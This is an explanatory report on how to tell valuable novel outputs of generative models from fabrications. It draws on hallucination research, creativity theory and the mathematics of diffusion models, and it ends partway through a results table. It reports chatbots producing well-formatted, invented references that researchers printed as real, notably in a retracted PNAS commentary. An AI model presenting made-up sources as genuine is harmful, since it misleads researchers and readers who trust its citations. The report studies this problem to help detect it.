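# Telling creative extrapolation apart from fabrication in the outputs of generative models

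## What it means for an output to depart from the training data

A generative model is a computer program that learns from a large collection of examples, such as texts, pictures or protein sequences, and produces new items of the same kind. Chatbots and image generators are the best known. Much of what these models produce appears nowhere in the examples. Some of it is valuable, like a new proof or a protein that works, and some of it is a mistake, like a source that does not exist or a hand with six fingers. The question is whether any principled criterion separates the two, preferably one that people can apply before they rely on the output.

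Two cases from July 2026 show the difficulty. The first involves the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It states that if the Jacobian determinant of a polynomial map $F: \mathbf{C}^n \to \mathbf{C}^n$ is a non-zero constant, then $F$ has a polynomial inverse (Tao, 2026, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*). A non-zero determinant guarantees that the map is invertible near each point, and the conjecture extends this to the whole space. On 20 July, Levent Alpöge posted a map from $\mathbf{C}^3$ to $\mathbf{C}^3$, constructed with the AI model Claude Fable 5, that disproves the conjecture. Its determinant is a non-zero constant, but it sends three different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Several people recomputed both facts by symbolic algebra, numerically and in exact fractions, according to 李, in *Fable“证伪”雅可比猜想，一纸公式破解百年数学难题！*.

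Two weeks earlier, the journal PNAS had retracted a commentary on the ageing brain. Its authors had used Microsoft Copilot to turn identification numbers from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, into formatted references. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that most of the dozen or so references appear in no public database. Such cases are common. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 invented citations in 2025.

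An ordinary reader can't tell from the text of a reference that it is invented. Maxim Topaz, a Columbia University researcher who led an audit of biomedical references, told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that invented references are well formatted and on topic, with real experts as authors and believable dates. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) describes a classifier that does somewhat better. Using only the text, it ranks a real and an invented reference correctly about 88% of the time. The main clue is that invented references list too few authors. This is a pattern in current models, and a model that listed more authors could remove the clue while still inventing just as many references.

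### How a model comes to produce new things

The standard account treats the training examples as draws from an unknown probability distribution $p$, the *training distribution*. Training adjusts the model so that its own distribution, $\hat{p}$, comes close to $p$, and generating an output means drawing a sample from $\hat{p}$. A language model usually draws one piece of a word at a time, each conditional on the text so far. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this piece-by-piece generation matters less than people tend to think, because the errors they study come from fitting a distribution at all.

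They also point out that a model that never errs would be easy to build. A program that replays random training documents makes no mistakes if the documents contain none. But it is a poor estimate of $p$, since it gives zero probability to every sentence missing from the collection. A perfect copy of $p$ would also avoid errors, but would take a prohibitive amount of data. Real models fall short of a perfect copy but do more than replay, so they give probability to strings that no training example contained. People want generative models for such outputs, which this report calls *departures*, whether they are good or bad.

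### Four meanings of "outside the training data"

People use the phrase for at least four different things.

In the simplest sense, an output departs from the training data if it does not appear in the training examples. This is true of almost any new paragraph, and very likely of both Alpöge's map and the references in PNAS.

An item may instead have low probability, under $p$ or under $\hat{p}$. This differs from absence, because a sample can by chance omit an ordinary sentence and include a rare typing error. Length alone also makes outputs improbable. Any particular sequence of 100 fair coin tosses has a probability of $2^{-100}$, about $8 \times 10^{-31}$, however ordinary it looks. Low probability also does not reliably distinguish errors from correct outputs. Kalai and colleagues give the example of birthdays, where each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the data contain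 no information about someone's birthday, a model has no basis for giving the right date more probability than any of the wrong ones.

The *support* of a distribution is the set of outputs to which it gives a probability above zero. Kalai and colleagues assume in their proofs that $p$ gives errors no probability, which places every error outside its support. But a correct output can also lie outside the support, if nobody would ever have written it. No finite sample could settle whether the Jacobian counterexample had zero probability in the text of early 2026 or only a minute one. The model's own support is even less useful as a test, because language models commonly give every string some positive probability. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) notes that any such model must produce falsehoods at some rate.

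The remaining meaning is geometric. If each example is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, then the examples are points in a space, and an output departs from them when it lies outside the region they span. This region is usually the *convex hull*, the set of all weighted averages of the examples. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around a set of pins. A new point is an *interpolation* if it lies inside the hull and an *extrapolation* if it lies outside.

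### In high dimensions almost everything is an extrapolation

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) argues that new points practically never fall inside the convex hull of the training data, so the hull cannot be used to distinguish where a model is reliable from where it is not.

"Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation" starts from a theorem that Bárány and Füredi proved in 1988. The theorem concerns $N$ points drawn uniformly from a ball in $d$ dimensions, and one more point drawn the same way. As $d$ grows, the probability that the new point lies in the convex hull of the others tends to 1 if $N$ exceeds $2^{d/2}/d$, and to 0 if $N$ is smaller. For $d = 100$, the threshold is about 11 trillion points. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions, so the same formula gives a threshold of about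 $10^{459}$ examples.

The reason is that most of the volume in high dimensions lies near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) had pointed out a year earlier. In a 100-dimensional ball, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. A point is outside the hull if it is more extreme than all the examples in at least one direction, and with so many directions there is nearly always one where it is.

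Real pictures are not uniform draws from a ball, so Balestriero and colleagues tested the standard image collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (large ones). The share of test images inside the hull of the training images fell exponentially as they took more pixels into account. They also tested the internal representation of a trained network, which describes each picture by 512 numbers that are more meaningful than pixels. With 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, at least 90% of test images fell inside the hull. With 30, the share was 14% for MNIST, 1% for ImageNet and zero for CIFAR. Networks classify these same test images very well, so the fact that a picture is an extrapolation doesn't suggest that a network will get it wrong.

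Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, disputes the claim that networks always extrapolate. He took small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and compressed the activity of a 128-neuron layer into fewer numbers. Eight numbers, sometimes four, were enough to keep the classification accuracy, and in that compressed space nearly all the test images lay inside the convex hull of the training images. The same image can therefore be an interpolation in one set of coordinates and an extrapolation in another. This seems a fair objection, but it does not make the hull a good test of error. With 16 numbers, which left about half of the test images outside the hull, hull membership did not reliably predict whether the network classified an image correctly. Distance to the nearest training examples was a better predictor.

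These experiments concern images given to a classifier, but the same geometry applies to images produced by a generator. Practically every image in the ImageNet test set is an extrapolation in pixel space, yet these are ordinary photographs, so such extrapolation is not in itself a sign of error.

### Four outcomes of a judgement

If a departure from the training data is not always an error, a person or a system has to judge each one. Each departure can be accepted or rejected, rightly or wrongly, which gives four possible outcomes. The cases so far include an example of each.

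| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Good output | The Jacobian counterexample, after people had recomputed it | A real reference that an automatic audit flags as invented |
| Bad output | The invented references that PNAS printed in September 2025 | An invented reference that an editor caught in a manuscript of Topaz's, after Topaz had checked the list himself |

Kalai and colleagues model such a judge as a classifier for what they call the Is-It-Valid problem. Half of its test items are valid texts and half are random errors, and its error rate gives equal weight to accepting an error and rejecting a valid text. These assumptions are convenient for proving a theorem, but in practice valid texts and errors are rarely equally common, and the two kinds of mistake are rarely equally serious.

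Topaz's audit shows what uneven proportions do. It covered about 2.47 million papers and 125 million references. The rates he gave to 林, 16.7 invented references per 10,000 review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 other papers, come to a few thousand in all. A checker that wrongly flagged only one real reference in a thousand would raise some 125,000 false alarms, and the true finds would drown in them. Topaz named false alarms as the project's hardest technical problem. (Yin's estimate for 2025 alone is dozens of times higher than Topaz's total. The two audits cover different collections, but a gap of that size suggests that a lot also depends on where each one draws the line.)

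Strict filters can also reject correct results. Over the decades, people announced several refutations of the Jacobian conjecture that turned out to have gaps, as 李 notes. A mathematician who dismissed every such announcement unread would have had an excellent record until July 2026. Requiring agreement between models is another strict filter, and it works well for references. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, keeping only citations that at least three models agreed on raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. But this works because several models have learned of the same existing paper, and the same filter would probably reject a new counterexample that one model found once.

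### New, right, and presented as right

Arguments about these cases often run together three questions. Is the output new? Is it right? Does the text present it as right?

Whether an output is new, whether it is correct, and whether it is presented as correct are separate questions. A model that repeats an outdated fact from its training data presents a wrong answer as right, but the answer is not new. A bookshop that a model makes up for a short story is new and matches nothing in the world, but it is not presented as real. The same bookshop in a reply to a tourist is a *fabrication*, which is a departure presented as true (or, for a picture or a protein, as fit for some purpose) when it is not. A *creative extrapolation* is a departure that turns out to be correct or valuable by the standard that applies to it. Theories of creativity generally require some kind of value as well as novelty.

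A text can present a claim more or less firmly. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue that evaluators should not treat "X is likely true" as "X is true". On their account, "X is 70% likely" is a claim about a probability and can be checked as one. A guess that is labelled as a guess can therefore be new and wrong without being a fabrication.

Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, instead distinguish creativity from hallucination by intention. They describe creativity as deliberate and goal-directed, and hallucinations as usually unwanted by both the designer and the user, though they acknowledge a grey zone. Intention doesn't help much with the cases above, because Alpöge wanted a correct answer and the researchers in PNAS wanted real references, and they could find out whether they had them only by checking.

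### What researchers mean by "hallucination"

The word "hallucination" has no settled meaning. Liu and colleagues trace it to work on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text, and the idea of comparing output with a source carried over to summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, count a summary as hallucinated if the document doesn't support every part of it. They separate *intrinsic* hallucinations, which misuse material from the document, from *extrinsic* ones, which add material that a reader could not infer from it. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines intrinsic output as contradicting the source and extrinsic output as impossible to verify from it. For example, if an article reports that the FDA approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary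 saying the FDA rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination, while a summary that adds unmentioned Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine contains an extrinsic one.

By this definition, an extrinsic hallucination can be true. In a study by Maynez and colleagues, one system correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article gave no year. They call this a factual hallucination and consider it acceptable if it improves the summary. However, their annotators found that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, though the systems they tested are now long out of date.

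A chatbot often has no source document to compare its output with, so later authors needed another standard, and many used facts about the world. Hallucination came to mean a plausible falsehood, which is how Kalai and colleagues mainly use the term. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *HalluLens* that this confuses hallucination with factuality. They define extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, and intrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the input. Under these definitions, if a model's training data end in 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host, the answer is out of date but not hallucinated. If a user supplies a document that places the 2024 games on Mars and asks where the document puts them, the answer "Paris" is factually correct but hallucinated.

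The two cases from July 2026 show that the choice of standard can change the verdict. The references in PNAS are hallucinations whether they are judged against the truth or against the training data. The Jacobian counterexample is true, so it is not a hallucination by the first standard. By the second, the verdict depends on how much inference one allows. The training data probably contained no statement of the result, so on a narrow reading it lacks support. But Maynez and colleagues exempt whatever a reader can infer from the source, and the result follows from the definitions of a polynomial and a determinant, which the data certainly contained. If there is no limit on inference, this exemption covers every provable theorem.

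Liu and colleagues try to combine all of these definitions into one. An evaluator must state a *reference world* (a document, a database, the rules of chess), which part of it the model can access, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in the output is then true, false or unknown, and the output hallucinates if at least one claim is false. The scheme makes disagreements easy to locate. For example, suppose a model is asked where Sherlock Holmes lives and answers, "He is fictional and has no real address." The answer is false if the reference world is a passage in which he lives in Baker Street, and true if it is the actual world.

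For open-ended questions they recommend a bounded, dated reference, such as a snapshot of Wikipedia, and they concede that this measures consistency with the reference rather than truth. The difference is small for most factual questions but large for a discovery. A snapshot from June 2026 lists the Jacobian conjecture as open, so an evaluator relying on it could reach no verdict on Alpöge's map beyond "unknown".

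## What theories of creativity require beyond novelty

Comparing something new with a snapshot of existing knowledge can't establish whether it is any good. Creativity researchers faced this problem long before generative models existed. A program that printed random letters would depart from any training data almost at once, but nobody would call the result creative. Theories of creativity therefore require something besides novelty, and for most of them it is value.

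Philosophers often trace this *value condition* to a passage on artistic genius that Immanuel Kant published in 1790. Kant describes genius as a talent for making things that can't be made by following a definite rule, so its main characteristic is originality. But "there can also be original nonsense", he writes, so the products of genius must also be exemplary, meaning that others can use them as a standard for judging. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), psychologists so widely define creativity as novelty combined with value that this is known as the standard definition. By value they usually mean usefulness, effectiveness or fitness for the task. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, the cognitive scientist Boden (2009) defines value more broadly, to include anything interesting, useful, beautiful, simple or richly complex. Her *Creativity in a nutshell*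 adds that a creative idea must also be surprising.

The standard definition gives the right answers for Alpöge's map and the references in PNAS, but only if the person applying it already knows which of them is correct.

### New to the maker and new to history

Boden calls an idea *P-creative* (P for psychological) if it is valuable and new to the person or program that produced it. It is also *H-creative* (H for historical) if nobody had had it before. Newton's calculus would be P-creative even if Leibniz had invented it first, provided Newton didn't copy it. The BACON programs, which Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and others developed from the mid-1970s, derived Boyle's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law from old experimental data. The laws were new to the programs, although physicists already knew them.

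Output that departs from the training data is new in roughly the psychological sense, meaning new to the model, since the model worked from those data. It may still repeat something from a journal that the data left out, in which case it isn't new to history. The distinction matters for deciding who deserves credit for a result, but it doesn't help to find errors, because an invented reference is usually new to history too.

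### Why changing the rules is the hard case

Boden also distinguishes three ways of producing new ideas. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in new ways, as when William Harvey described the heart as a pump. An early program called JAPE did this with puns ("What kind of murderer has fibre? A cereal killer."). *Exploratory* creativity works within what Boden calls a conceptual space, such as chess or English grammar, which is a style of thinking with its own, mostly unwritten, rules. Most work by professional artists and scientists is exploratory. *Transformational* creativity changes one of the rules. Boden's example is the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé, who had to drop the rule that all organic molecules are strings of carbon atoms before he could propose that benzene is a ring.

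By this classification, the Jacobian counterexample is probably exploratory, even though it was surprising. The map obeys the ordinary rules of algebra, and the conjecture had already defined what a counterexample would have to do, so people could check it easily.

A transformation is harder to judge because it breaks a rule that people have been using to recognise mistakes. If chemists assume that molecules are strings, a ring counts as an error. Anyone who checks proposals against the old rules will reject a brilliant change of rule along with the blunders. Boden mentions Ignaz Semmelweis, whom people reviled for claiming that doctors could prevent childbed fever by washing their hands, and Vincent van Gogh, who sold one painting in his lifetime. Semmelweis's claim could be tested by whether fewer mothers died, but there was no comparable test, independent of taste, for van Gogh's paintings.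 Boden concludes that identifying creativity is not purely scientific and needs "socially generated judgments", which are fairly stable in science and much less so in art and fashion.

She also describes a program that changed its rules too freely. In 1991 Karl Sims published a system that made 12 images at a time and let a person pick one or two to breed from. Its random mutations could nest one image-generating program inside another, so a picture might look nothing like its parents. People who tried to steer it towards certain colours or shapes soon gave up, because unwanted features kept appearing. No style lasted long enough for anyone to explore it or learn what a good example looked like.

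Boden admits there is no sharp line between exploring a space and transforming it, because even a trivial change to a rule makes something possible that was impossible before. Someone has to judge whether the change is superficial or fundamental.

### Ritchie's criteria

In *Some Empirical Criteria for Attributing Creativity to a Computer Program*, the computer scientist Ritchie (2007) tried to make such judgements precise enough to measure. His framework starts from a set $B$ of *basic items*, all the outputs of the right data type, such as all strings of words. Two ratings give each item a number between 0 and 1. The *typicality* rating, $typ$, measures how far the item belongs to the intended kind, and the *value* rating, $val$, measures how good an example it is. For a joke generator, these correspond to asking people "is this a joke?" and "how funny is it?" Ritchie needed a separate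 typicality rating because the programs of his day often failed to produce the intended kind of item, and many of their poems were not recognisable as poems.

$R$ is the set of results that the program produced. The *inspiring set* $I$ contains the known examples that guided the program's construction, which for a present-day generative model would be more or less its training data. Ritchie then picks out the items whose ratings fall within a given range:

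$$T_{a,b}(X) = \{x \in X \mid a \le typ(x) \le b\}, \qquad V_{a,b}(X) = \{x \in X \mid a \le val(x) \le b\}$$

An item is typical if its typicality is at least $\alpha$, atypical if its typicality is at most $\beta$, and good if its value is at least $\gamma$. Ritchie lists 18 criteria, most of which are ratios and a few of which are averages, where $\mathrm{ratio}(X, Y)$ is the size of $X$ divided by the size of $Y$. A program meets a criterion if its ratio or average exceeds some threshold $\theta$, though people who have used the criteria mostly just report the numbers. Ritchie has no rating for novelty and instead breaks it down into being atypical and not being in the inspiring set.

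Suppose that a program produces 200 outputs, of which 150 are typical and 50 are atypical. Suppose also that judges rate 60 of the typical outputs and 10 of the atypical ones highly, and that 20 of the typical outputs are copies from the inspiring set.

| Criterion | Ratio | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $\mathrm{ratio}(V_{\gamma,1}(R) \cap T_{\alpha,1}(R),\ T_{\alpha,1}(R))$ | Share of typical outputs that are good | 60/150 = 0.40 |
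| 6 | $\mathrm{ratio}(V_{\gamma,1}(R) \cap T_{0,\beta}(R),\ R)$ | Share of all outputs that are atypical and good | 10/200 = 0.05 |
| 7 | $\mathrm{ratio}(V_{\gamma,1}(R) \cap T_{0,\beta}(R),\ T_{0,\beta}(R))$ | Share of atypical outputs that are good | 10/50 = 0.20 |
| 10a | $1 - \mathrm{ratio}(I \cap R,\ R)$ | Share of outputs that are not copies | 180/200 = 0.90 |
| 18 | $\mathrm{ratio}(V_{\gamma,1}(R-I) \cap T_{0,\beta}(R-I),\ R-I)$ | Share of new outputs that are atypical and good | 10/180 ≈ 0.06 |

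Criterion 7 comes closest to the problem of separating good departures from bad ones. In the example, an atypical output is half as likely to be good as a typical one. An editor who rejected everything atypical would discard 40 bad items and 10 good ones, possibly the best in the set. The ratio doesn't help find those 10, because it is calculated from verdicts the judges have already given.

Colton, Pease and Ritchie (2001), in *The Effect of Input Knowledge on Creativity*, borrow Karl Popper's idea that a good theory explains more than the facts its author had in mind. They argue that a program, similarly, earns no credit for outputs that its programmer carefully tailored it to produce, and must also produce valuable outputs outside the inspiring set, $I$. They call these the *creative set*, $C = V - I$, where $V$ is the set of valuable outputs. If $R$ is the set of all outputs, the departures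 are $R - I$, and the hard part is to tell which of them belong to $C$.

In practice, scores depend a good deal on where people set the thresholds. Ritchie reports results from Gervás, whose program WASP composes four-line stanzas modelled on a sixteenth-century Spanish sonnet. Volunteers rated 168 of them. With all the thresholds at 0.7, 36% of the typical stanzas and 12% of the atypical ones counted as good. When Gervás lowered all the thresholds to 0.5 for the same stanzas and ratings, the figure for atypical stanzas fell to zero. When he kept the typicality threshold at 0.7 and lowered the value threshold to 0.3, it rose to 45%. Ritchie suggests that judges could set the thresholds by rating human work in the same way. Some of his 18 criteria reward typical outputs and others atypical ones. He expected people to choose the criteria that suited their purpose, not to require a program to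 do well on all of them.

### A program that passes by luck

In 2008 Ventura, in *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, tried to break these criteria in order to improve them. He imagined a program called RASTER that has to make black-and-white pictures of recognisable scenes, 450 by 350 pixels in size. It works as follows:

1. Set every pixel to black or white at random.
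2. Take a random picture from the web and convert it to black and white.
3. Measure the difference between the two. If it is below a threshold $\theta_f$, output the random pattern, and otherwise start again.

RASTER is a thought experiment. Running it would be hopeless because there are $2^{157{,}500}$ (about $10^{47{,}412}$) possible pictures of this size, and nearly all of them look like static. But with unlimited time it would eventually output something, and Ventura works out how it would score on Ritchie's criteria.

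These pictures are judged only on whether people can recognise them, so typicality and value are the same rating. No examples guided the design, so the inspiring set is empty. As $\theta_f$ approaches zero, everything RASTER outputs approaches a real picture. Most of the 18 criteria then become redundant, undefined or trivial, and Ventura counts three that still apply: the average value of the outputs, the share of them that are good, and the share that are not copies of the inspiring set. RASTER scores a perfect 1 on all three. It scores 0 on the criteria for good but atypical outputs only because each picture's typicality and value ratings are always the same.

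Ventura thinks that RASTER is definitely not creative. If he is right, new and highly rated products are not enough to show that the system that made them is creative. The ratings are still right about RASTER's pictures, which are recognisable. But RASTER generates its patterns at random and selects among them only through the comparison in step 3, so the quality of the pictures comes entirely from that comparison, which is no drawback for someone who only wants a recognisable picture.

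The experiment also shows a weakness in how the criteria treat novelty. In the limit, RASTER's outputs are copies of pictures already on the web. They count as new only because Ventura leaves the web out of the inspiring set, reasoning that it does not guide the search. He notes that one could also require a minimum difference from the web picture. Either way, a novelty score depends on which existing works one compares the output with, and the same problem arises whenever people measure novelty against a corpus.

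Ventura suggests a nineteenth criterion to exclude RASTER. If $D$ is the set of items that the program discarded, then $\mathrm{ratio}(R, D \cup R)$ should exceed some threshold. RASTER would fail this by a very wide margin. He is less sure about iRASTER, a variant that mutates example pictures instead of starting from static. It would be much faster, and it meets six of the seven criteria that apply to it. Efficiency is worth measuring, especially where each check costs money, but it is a property of the whole search and would not show whether any particular picture was good.

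### Whether the process should count

Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, argues that Ritchie was wrong to look only at products. He imagines an art lover at an exhibition with two paintings, both apparently random arrangements of dots. One artist explains that each dot represents a friend, with its colour showing how she feels about them and its position showing how close they are. The other says he dabbed paint on at random. The art lover wants to buy the painting about friends, but a week later he can't tell which one it is, so he buys neither. Colton thinks this is perfectly reasonable, because people who buy art care about the effort, ingenuity and skill behind it, and two works that look the same can differ in all of these.

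Colton proposes calling a program creative only if its behaviour seems skilful, appreciative and imaginative. A program is appreciative if it can judge its subject or its own work. He denies that the drawing program AARON is creative, despite its exhibitions around the world, because it cannot judge the value of its own pictures.

Ritchie had already given his reasons for leaving process out, while conceding that this might be his most contentious assumption. People usually judge human creativity from the work, because they can't observe what went on in the artist's head. Judging machines by their inner workings would therefore make the test harder for them than for people, a complaint he had made in *Assessing Creativity* (2001) against Boden's demand that a program explicitly transform its conceptual space. Including a mechanism in the definition of creativity also risks circularity, because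 researchers want to find out which mechanisms produce creative results. Ritchie adds that if an artist invents an ingenious method, one can rate the method itself as a product.

Colton's three qualities don't obviously rule out RASTER either. Ventura argues that it has imagination because it searches at random, appreciation because it measures each result, and skill because it outputs only recognisable pictures. This reads the terms somewhat loosely, but they are vague enough to allow it.

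The dispute seems to matter more for art than for facts, as Colton's own work suggests. He says that judging by output alone was more than adequate when he developed HR, a program that invents mathematical concepts. HR found that every odd *refactorable* number is a perfect square. (A number is refactorable if the number of its divisors is one of its divisors, as with 9, which has three divisors.) We can prove this without knowing how HR found it. All the divisors of an odd number are odd, so an odd refactorable number has an odd number of divisors, and only perfect squares do.

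Another problem with using process to separate good departures from bad ones is that the same process often produces both. A language model generates both real and invented references by sampling, so a description of the sampling doesn't reveal which are real. Knowing that the system had looked up each reference in a database would help, but only because the lookup checks the output.

Some philosophers place a stronger requirement on the process. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Berys Gaut holds that only agents can make creative things, so a snowflake may be new and beautiful but is not creative. In *Creativity in the Age of AI*, Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026) reply that advances in generative AI are a reason to stop treating intentional agency as a general condition of creativity, though they keep it for particular contexts. In either case, the condition would apply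 equally to everything a given model produces, so it would either exclude both the counterexample and the false references or admit both.

### Hills and Bird against the value condition

In *Creativity Without Value*, Hills and Bird (2018) argue for dropping value from the definition of creativity. They define it as a disposition to have many new ideas, to produce them by using the imagination, and to carry them through to completion, whether or not the ideas are any good.

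Hills and Bird's best-known example is a torturer who keeps devising new methods. The methods are terrible, but it seems wrong to deny that they can be creative. Gaut answers that a creative thing only has to be good *of its kind*, and a method of torture can be good as torture. Hills and Bird imagine a new variation on the rack that kills the victim too quickly. It is no good even as torture, yet somebody may have used a great deal of creativity to think of it. They make the same point about Gottlob Frege, who tried to derive mathematics from the laws of logic in his *Grundgesetze*. The system was inconsistent, so it failed at its main purpose. It did inspire Bertrand Russell, but Hills and Bird say Frege would have been just as creative if he had never published it.

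Hills and Bird's psychological argument against the value condition bears more directly on generative models. William Herschel discovered Uranus and infrared radiation, but he also believed that the Moon was like the English countryside and that the Sun was cool and inhabited. A defender of the value condition must say either that Herschel had two separate dispositions, only one of which was creativity, or that he had a single disposition that counts as creativity only when it turns out well. Hills and Bird find the first option psychologically unrealistic. The second conflicts with how people use the word "creative", since they readily apply it to bad ideas, which they would not do if the word excluded them by definition.

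Hills and Bird think that people have misread Kant. A few pages after his remark about nonsense, Kant writes that taste must discipline genius, "clipping its wings", which would hardly be necessary if genius could produce only valuable things. Hills and Bird also say that the usual argument from original nonsense is invalid. If nonsense isn't creative, then creativity requires more than originality, but the further requirement need not be value. It could be imagination, which a meaningless string of letters doesn't involve.

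This last point seems correct, but other parts of the case are weaker. Hills and Bird claim that people can recognise creativity without assessing value, and offer the Britannia Bridge of 1850 as an example. Its designer built it from two rectangular iron tubes, which raised the longest wrought-iron span from 10 metres to 140. They say one can see how creative this was without knowing whether the bridge was beautiful or whether anyone benefited from the railway. But their description already implies that the bridge was strong enough to carry trains, which is value in the psychologists' sense of effectiveness. If the tubes had buckled under the first locomotive, the design would be much less impressive. Hills and Bird could reply that a collapsed bridge may still be imaginative, like the failed rack. That is plausible as a claim about the engineer, but less so as a claim about the bridge.

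Other philosophers defend the value condition. Sánchez-Dorado (2020), in *Novel & worthy*, argues against Hills and Bird that creativity is a "thick" epistemic concept, meaning one that both describes and evaluates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a comparison with "progress". All progress involves change, but people call a change progress only if they think it is for the better.

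The dispute over whether creativity requires value matters little for telling good departures from bad ones. If Hills and Bird are right that it doesn't, and we leave aside whether a program can have imagination or motivation, then the invented references could be as creative as the Jacobian counterexample, and "creative" is the wrong word for the difference between them. Hills and Bird hold that creativity tends to produce valuable work only where a tradition of good examples guides it and good judgement picks out which new ideas have value. Their article *Against creativity* (2018) goes further and argues that greater creativity is often in tension with producing value. On the standard definition, the same judgement is part of deciding what counts as creative. Both views need this judgement, although there are also value-free definitions that try to replace it with learnable structure.

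### Where the value rating comes from

Ritchie deliberately left open how to determine $val$, and the studies he reviews did it in different ways. One study tested Dupond, a program that paraphrases sentences by swapping words for synonyms or more general terms. The researchers measured value first by whether the new sentence had the same meaning as the original, and then by whether it was easier to understand. For one version of the program, 50% of the outputs were good by the first measure and 5% by the second. Another program, Divago, invents new concepts, such as combinations of a horse and a bird, to meet a goal that the user sets. Its developers measured value by how well each concept met the goal, which was also what the program searched for. In one of three domains, its outputs got a perfect average of 1.0. Ritchie points out that this is a different task from aiming at some hazy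 idea of a good poem or melody, though he does not call it wrong.

Gaut's suggestion that a thing should be good of its kind runs into a similar difficulty because, as Hills and Bird object, most things belong to several kinds. Boden describes an example from the University of Sussex, where a team used simulated evolution to design electronic oscillators in real hardware. One circuit turned out to be a primitive radio receiver, which picked up a signal from a nearby computer monitor and modified it. It was something of a cheat as an oscillator but remarkable as a sensor that nobody had designed. Boden uses it to answer critics who thought that only biology could produce a new kind of sense organ.

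Hills and Bird say that the relevant kind is typically the one the maker intended. With a generative model, it is more natural to use the kind the user asked for. In the case of the made-up bookshop, the user might have asked for a short story or for advice for a tourist. Even when the kind is clear, someone still has to apply the standard. Boden predicted in *Creativity and artificial intelligence* that AI would find it easier to generate new ideas than to evaluate them automatically. We can't evaluate a new style of painting with a calculation like the one that settled Alpöge's map, or with a database search like those that can expose an invented reference.

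## How image models produce both new pictures and impossible ones

Researchers understand the origin of new outputs best in *diffusion models*, image generators that make a picture by removing noise step by step. For some small diffusion models, a formula can predict which new picture the model will make from a given sample of noise. Diffusion models also make mistakes, such as hands with six fingers. If good and bad departures from the training data had different origins, researchers should be able to see the difference in these models.

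### Why a perfect learner would only copy

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to each training image in small steps until only noise is left, and a neural network learns to undo the steps. To do this, the network has to learn the *score function*, $s_t(x) = \nabla_x \log p_t(x)$, where $p_t$ is the distribution of images at noise level $t$. The score gives the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture $x$ would raise its probability fastest. To make a new picture, the network starts from fresh noise.

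For a finite training set $x_1, \dots, x_N$, the exact score has a simple formula, which Kamb and Ganguli (2025), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, take as their starting point:

$$s_t(x) = \frac{1}{1-\bar\alpha_t} \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(x)\left(\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i - x\right)$$

Here $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 (no noise) to 0 (only noise), and $w_i(x)$ is the probability that $x$ is a noisy version of training image $x_i$. Each training image pulls the picture towards itself with a strength that depends on $w_i$. As the picture gets closer to one of them, that image's $w_i$ grows, which strengthens its pull. Soon one image's $w_i$ is nearly 1, and the process ends in an exact copy of that image. A diffusion model that did its training task perfectly would therefore never produce anything new, and Kamb and Ganguli conclude that any originality must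 come from doing the task imperfectly.

"Perfectly" here means perfectly for the training images. As with text, a model that matched the distribution those images came from would produce new and valid outputs. But nobody can calculate the exact score of that distribution from a finite set of examples, except in toy cases where the researchers designed the distribution.

### Mosaics of patches

Kamb and Ganguli study *convolutional* networks, which can't learn the exact score for two reasons. Such a network calculates the change to each pixel from a limited window of neighbouring pixels (*locality*), so it can't compare the whole picture with a whole training image. It also applies the same calculation everywhere (*translation equivariance*), so the position of a pixel makes no difference. Kamb and Ganguli worked out the best approximation to the score under each restriction:

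- With equivariance alone, the model produces training images shifted up, down or sideways.
- With locality alone, each patch of the picture moves towards the patch at the same position in some training image. Patches that are far apart can move towards different images.
- With both, a patch can move towards a training patch from any position in any image.

The last two produce a mosaic in which every pixel has the colour of the central pixel of the training patch that its surroundings most resemble. The paper's simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and a window of 3 by 3 pixels. A picture fits the rule if every pixel has the majority colour of the 3 by 3 square around it. A black stripe two pixels wide fits, but a lone black pixel on white does not. The number of pictures that fit grows exponentially with the size of the image, even though the model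 was trained on only two.

Real networks are a little more complicated. Most pad the edges of an image with zeros, which gives pixels near the edge some information about their position. The window also shrinks during generation, so the model settles the broad layout first and the details later. Kamb and Ganguli measured this shrinkage in trained networks, the only thing they had to calibrate. They then gave their formula and the networks the same starting noise and compared the pictures. The table shows the median $r^2$, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

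| Network | MNIST (digits) | FashionMNIST (clothes) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| U-Net | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| U-Net with attention | | | 0.77 | |

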